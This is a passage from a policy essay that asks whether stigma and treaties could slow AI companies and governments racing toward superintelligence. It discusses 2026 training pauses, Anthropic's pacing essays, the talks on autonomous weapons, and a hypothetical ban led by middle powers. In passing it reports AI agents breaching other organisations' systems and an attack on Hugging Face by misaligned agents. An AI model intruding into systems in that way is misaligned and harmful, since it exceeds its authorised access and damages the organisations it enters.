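Security incidents explain these pauses best. Each pause came soon after a breach and covered the kinds of work in which breaches had happened or might happen again. OpenAI also restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, which we would expect if it had paused to repair a fault, not because it had become ashamed of its goal. Any company would rather say it is fixing a problem than giving in to critics, but the earlier campaigns had shamed these same companies for years without producing a pause.

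On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of more capable misaligned agents might do. He also dismissed the 2023 proposal for a pause, arguing that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from. Campaigners may reply that they were right early, but he evidently does not think they persuaded him.

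Staff pressure probably affected the timing of the essay. It appeared days after Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. But staff and management were saying much the same thing by then, so it is hard to tell which group was influencing the other.

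Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a more cynical reading, that Amodei's essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But Anthropic announced its largest voluntary delay after it went public in November, when it had less to gain from impressing new investors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

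Expected regulation explains November better than August. President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, so in August the companies had little reason to fear a strict federal law. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed principles for legislation. A company that expects a law has good reason to propose one it can accept and to show that it already complies.

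Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives some support to this suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. We will learn more about his motives from the bills his company supports next year.

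Liability is the explanation with the least evidence. A company whose AI agents break into other firms might well fear being sued for damages, and the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) links to a report of a lawsuit that seeks to stop five companies from developing AI. No executive has given liability as a reason, though lawyers would advise against saying so.

Stigma probably still played a part, though a smaller one. When the breach came, the idea of slowing down was already familiar, and thousands of people inside the companies had heard the arguments for it. Without the campaigns, OpenAI might have fixed its test environment and said nothing about the pace of the industry. Similarly, accidental fallout from the 1954 Bikini test strengthened the case that opponents of nuclear testing were already making. But they won a temporary halt to testing, whereas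 AI companies have agreed only to move a little more slowly towards superintelligence.

### How the companies answer

Anthropic presents its work as a duty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company at the forefront can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety practices. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. If this is accurate, a good reputation influences AI companies because they compete for a small number of researchers. But it does so by rewarding the better company, without making it disreputable to build superintelligence.

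Amodei also blames rivals, calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Nuclear-armed states answer their critics in a similar way, by claiming a higher purpose and pointing to someone worse. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No nuclear-armed government has offered as much, but Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met.

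The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by staying ahead, draws others towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear that rules of the kind Amodei proposes would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The NPT gave similar approval to the five recognized nuclear powers. Such approval is a real drawback of half-measures, though the treaty probably also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

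The slowdown has not yet spread far. Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing frontier models in the autumn. Actualno reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day it disclosed the delay, so investors were not punishing it for caution or for building AI.

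### What stigma could make worse

Stigma is most likely to drive out employees who share the critics' fears and leave behind those who think the fears are silly. Miller's strategy would first remove the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and if they had all left a year earlier, they could not have written it as insiders. But worried employees who stay also help to build the technology and make their employer look responsible. Coxon drew attention to the danger by resigning, which an employee can do only once.

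Miller's strategy also depends on companies needing scarce researchers, and this may not last. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models write more than 80 percent of its code. If AI systems take over more of the research, the remaining staff will have less power to stop the work by walking out.

Companies that expect condemnation may also tell the public less. Much of what outsiders know about the breaches of 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024, the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that current and former employees of the two companies had complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according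 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that kind of slowdown, the most dangerous systems would keep running where no outsider could see them. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside each company would help, and Anthropic has begun to do this.

Opposition to superintelligence was bipartisan in 2025. In FLI's poll, the people who wanted it stopped or delayed had about the same political views as adults overall, and the signatories of the statement ranged from Bannon to Rice. The small group who favored going ahead leaned Republican. Since then, Trump has rejected calls to slow down, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. If voters come to associate the cause with one party, shaming AI companies will work only on the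 half of the country that already disapproves of them.

There has also been some violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat it linked to a former member of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at Altman's house. Neither case shows that campaigners caused the violence, and PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence. Miller argued in 2023 that violence would ruin the cause. But he also wants the public to see AI researchers as traitors to their species, and a movement that spreads this view cannot control who adopts it or how they act on it.

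## Could stigma constrain governments that refuse limits on AI?

President Trump refuses binding limits on AI. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That month he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills, so the United States may well accept no strict limits before his term ends in 2029.

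China regulates its AI companies more tightly. Since 2023 it has required them to register public chatbots and assess their security, and in July 2026 it added rules for AI services that imitate people. These rules cover how a service affects its users and don't limit how capable the underlying system may become. But they show that Beijing can restrain its companies when it wants to, so stigma would have to make it want to keep them from building superintelligence.

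The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would also share methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

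A communication channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not slow the AI race. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

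The White House also uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, and says Xi agreed to use it. This could make it harder for campaigners to stigmatize superintelligence. Labelling is the first step in Link and Phelan's account of stigmatization, and a ban on superintelligence would sound absurd if people thought the word included translation apps.

### Thirteen years against killer robots

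Campaigners have spent more than a decade trying to stigmatize one use of AI, autonomous weapons. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The operator may not know what it will hit or when, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Stop Killer Robots is a coalition founded in 2013 that now has more than 300 member organizations. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest, such as systems that shoot down missiles.

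Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that the landmine campaign abandoned. The forum works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting that rule to prevent progress. In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

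Austria also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on a resolution every year since. The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
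|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Draft elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

Almost as many governments voted to negotiate rules in 2026 as voted to commission a report in 2023, which was a much smaller step.

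The United States has moved the other way. When the full Assembly voted in 2023, the opponents were Belarus, India, Mali and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2026 the United States voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. It had already supported a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed it a year later. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation feared a path towards global governance. Sagan thought that Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons partly to avoid being grouped with states like North Korea, but the American delegation was not deterred by voting alongside such states.

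China abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China's ambiguity is calculated, since China says it will favor a binding treaty once conditions are ripe.

### The review in Geneva

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), nearly 130 countries had agreed in September on a text defining autonomous weapons, but not on whether any rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed starting negotiations. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

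*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, a pro-treaty group founded by Beatrice Fihn, formerly of ICAN. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the majority offered to negotiate an instrument whose legal force states would settle later, but Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

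Experts have two more years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). A treaty is possible, but Russia or the United States can still block one in this forum.

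Accounts differ on how much the Americans were to blame. Løvold says both powers weakened the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Both accounts could be accurate, because the United States did not need to block a text that Russia was already blocking. The same report says that European and NATO states supported or were open to a new protocol, but it lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. States can easily support a protocol that they expect others to block, so the vote counts probably overstate how much the majority would give up.

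The objecting states did not openly defend letting machines decide whom to kill. Some said the existing laws of war were enough, and the American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control. Finnemore and Sikkink would take such justifications as a sign that a norm is emerging.

But governments can interpret "human control" loosely. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, and Antena 3 reports that the US has used AI targeting systems there. If a person approved each strike, the weapons were not autonomous, but at that speed the approval may not have meant much. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already been used in combat. The norm seems to have influenced how governments describe these weapons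 more than whether they develop them.

Campaigners may now leave the forum, as the landmine campaign did. On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of the Austrian parliament unanimously backed a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). But conditions are less favorable than they were for the landmine treaty in 1997, because the great powers expect to need autonomous drones, whereas they had little need of mines.

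### When shaming a state works

The Geneva result suggests that a large majority is not enough. Research on human rights suggests that the relationship between a government and its critics matters more than how many critics it has.

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that a government puts a useful relationship at risk when it ignores criticism from a friend, but risks little when it ignores an enemy, and its leader can win support at home by defying one. But governments are reluctant to criticize their friends and eager to discredit their enemies, so they tend to use shaming where it is least likely to work.

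Terman and Erik Voeten found evidence for this in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns having their human rights records examined. Other governments make recommendations, and the state under review decides which to accept. Governments criticized their strategic partners more gently, but states were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a very similar one from a rival. The comparison is useful because it holds the content of the criticism roughly constant, but governments may not carry out the recommendations they accept.

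Jack Snyder, who studies nationalism and human rights, explains why shaming can provoke defiance. When outsiders condemn a practice, people may hear contempt for their whole group and become angry instead of ashamed. Leaders can use that anger to build a movement in defense of the practice, and the movement may outlast the criticism. Snyder recommends using more restrained language and working with local reformers who have their own reasons to want change.

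Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found in *Hostile Forces* (2022) that the Chinese Communist Party censors some foreign criticism, but state media often publicize it when it comes from a rival such as the United States, because they can present it as an attack on China. In his survey experiments, hearing about American criticism tended to make Chinese respondents defend their country's record. An American campaign to shame China over AI would probably have the same effect, and Chinese criticism of American companies would hardly help campaigners in Washington.

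These findings may not fully apply to AI. A government accused of abusing its own citizens can tell foreigners to mind their own business, but that answer is weaker if an AI system built in California or Hangzhou could harm people everywhere. On the other hand, human rights abuses seldom help a government compete with a rival, so it cannot easily blame the rival for them. But Washington and Beijing can each say they must build advanced AI because the other will.

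If Terman is right, the critics who matter most to the United States are allies such as Britain, Japan and Germany. For China, they may be the developing countries whose support it seeks at the UN. African governments jointly called for binding rules on autonomous weapons in September, which may be one reason China abstains on the UN resolutions instead of voting no.

### A hundred states ban superintelligence

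Suppose that in 2028 a hundred states agree to a treaty that bans them from developing superintelligence or helping anyone else develop it. The United States and China do not join. The treaty could still affect them in several ways.

Countries that support limits on AI could most directly constrain those that refuse by withholding computer chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can produce, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. If all three countries stopped selling, American companies would have to rely on existing chips and factories for years. A Dutch refusal would cause problems even for factories that already have the machines, because ASML helps maintain them. China would lose less, since it already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

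But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, and ASML uses American components that Washington could withhold, so the Dutch example shows that chip controls work when a great power backs them. Sellers also cannot tell which chips will train superintelligence and which will run a hospital's software, so members would have to cut off nearly all sales or accept a buyer's promise they could not check.

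Members could also forbid large training runs in data centers on their territory. In 2025 OpenAI announced projects in Norway, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, so such bans would limit where American companies could expand. But the companies could still train their models at home and use the foreign sites to serve customers. Governments might also tolerate large training runs, as Germany, Japan and Britain tolerated American landmines on their soil.

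A treaty could restrict staff more directly than stigma alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to apply its ban to their citizens anywhere in the world, and a superintelligence treaty could do the same. A French engineer working on superintelligence in San Francisco would then risk prosecution at home. If Britain joined, Google DeepMind would have to move its most advanced work out of London. But the research group MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about three-quarters of the leading AI researchers at American institutions came from the United States or China. The treaty would not bind either group, and some of the other researchers would change their citizenship. Losing the rest could still hurt a company racing against a rival, unless its AI systems were by then doing most of the research.

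Members could refuse to buy from companies that try to build superintelligence. Losing those sales would hurt a company that earned a third of its revenue in member countries, particularly if it was borrowing heavily to build data centers. But investors who expect superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars might accept the loss, and Chinese companies could rely on their home market. The members' own businesses would also have to give up some of the best AI tools, and Washington might retaliate. In 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

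Finally, a treaty would make it harder for either government to claim to be a responsible leader in AI. This should matter more to China, which in 2025 proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and presents itself as a champion of developing countries. China would probably praise the treaty's aims but decline to join until conditions were right. Trump would be more likely to boast of staying out. A later American president might care more, and in the meantime members of Congress who want a ban could point to a hundred governments that agree with them. Chinese legislators have no such freedom, so the objection about open societies applies here too.

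Which states joined the treaty would therefore matter more than how many. If they resembled the members of the nuclear ban treaty, few would have chips, large data centers or leading researchers to withhold, and Washington and Beijing could ignore them. If they included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Britain, the treaty could delay both countries' work even if neither felt any shame. But these four are American allies, and none has joined the nuclear ban. They may have more reason to join this one, because no ally protects them with superintelligence yet.

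### Should the middle powers go first?

Middle powers are states such as Brazil, Canada or South Korea, which have some influence but cannot win a race to superintelligence. The argument that they should ban it first is that they would lose little by giving up the race. They would share the danger if someone lost control of superintelligence, and if nobody did, they would depend on whoever owned it.

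Waiting for the United States and China to join a ban would give each of them a veto, as the consensus rule gave Russia one in Geneva. A ban is also easier to agree on before a country has companies, jobs and armed forces that depend on the technology. The members could do slow work in advance, such as defining superintelligence and designing inspections, so that the great powers would have a treaty to join if an accident frightened them.

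This last point seems the strongest, because it would hold even if the treaty shamed nobody. The claim that members would give up little under a ban helps the case less than it seems to, because governments that give up nothing gain little moral authority. The middle powers with leverage would lose sales or strain alliances by using it, and some would prefer to build their own AI companies.

The hardest objection is that governments may value AI too highly for stigma to restrain them. Scharre and Lamberth found that military value mattered most in past arms control, and officials in both capitals seem to regard leadership in AI as vital. If they think superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a reputation for recklessness will matter little to them. But superintelligence is only valuable to a state that can control it. A nuclear warhead threatens mainly the enemy, whereas a system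 that nobody can control also threatens its owner. Leaders who came to believe this would have a selfish reason to stop, provided they could be fairly sure that their rival had stopped too. Persuading them of the danger may therefore achieve more than telling them that the work is shameful.

Secrecy would also weaken the treaty, and the treaty itself might encourage it. Companies that feared condemnation might disclose fewer accidents. A government that thought its lead was at risk could move its most dangerous work into a classified program, where investors and customers would have no influence and staff could not speak publicly.

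The remaining objection is that superintelligence, like most technologies still in development, has no visible victims. Even the campaign against autonomous weapons has trouble identifying victims, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a person approved a strike. The known victims of the 2026 breaches were organizations whose systems AI agents had entered. A worse accident with a system short of superintelligence could eventually create visible victims, as fallout did for the campaign against nuclear testing. The middle powers therefore have good reason to draft a treaty now, even if Washington and Beijing ignore it at first.
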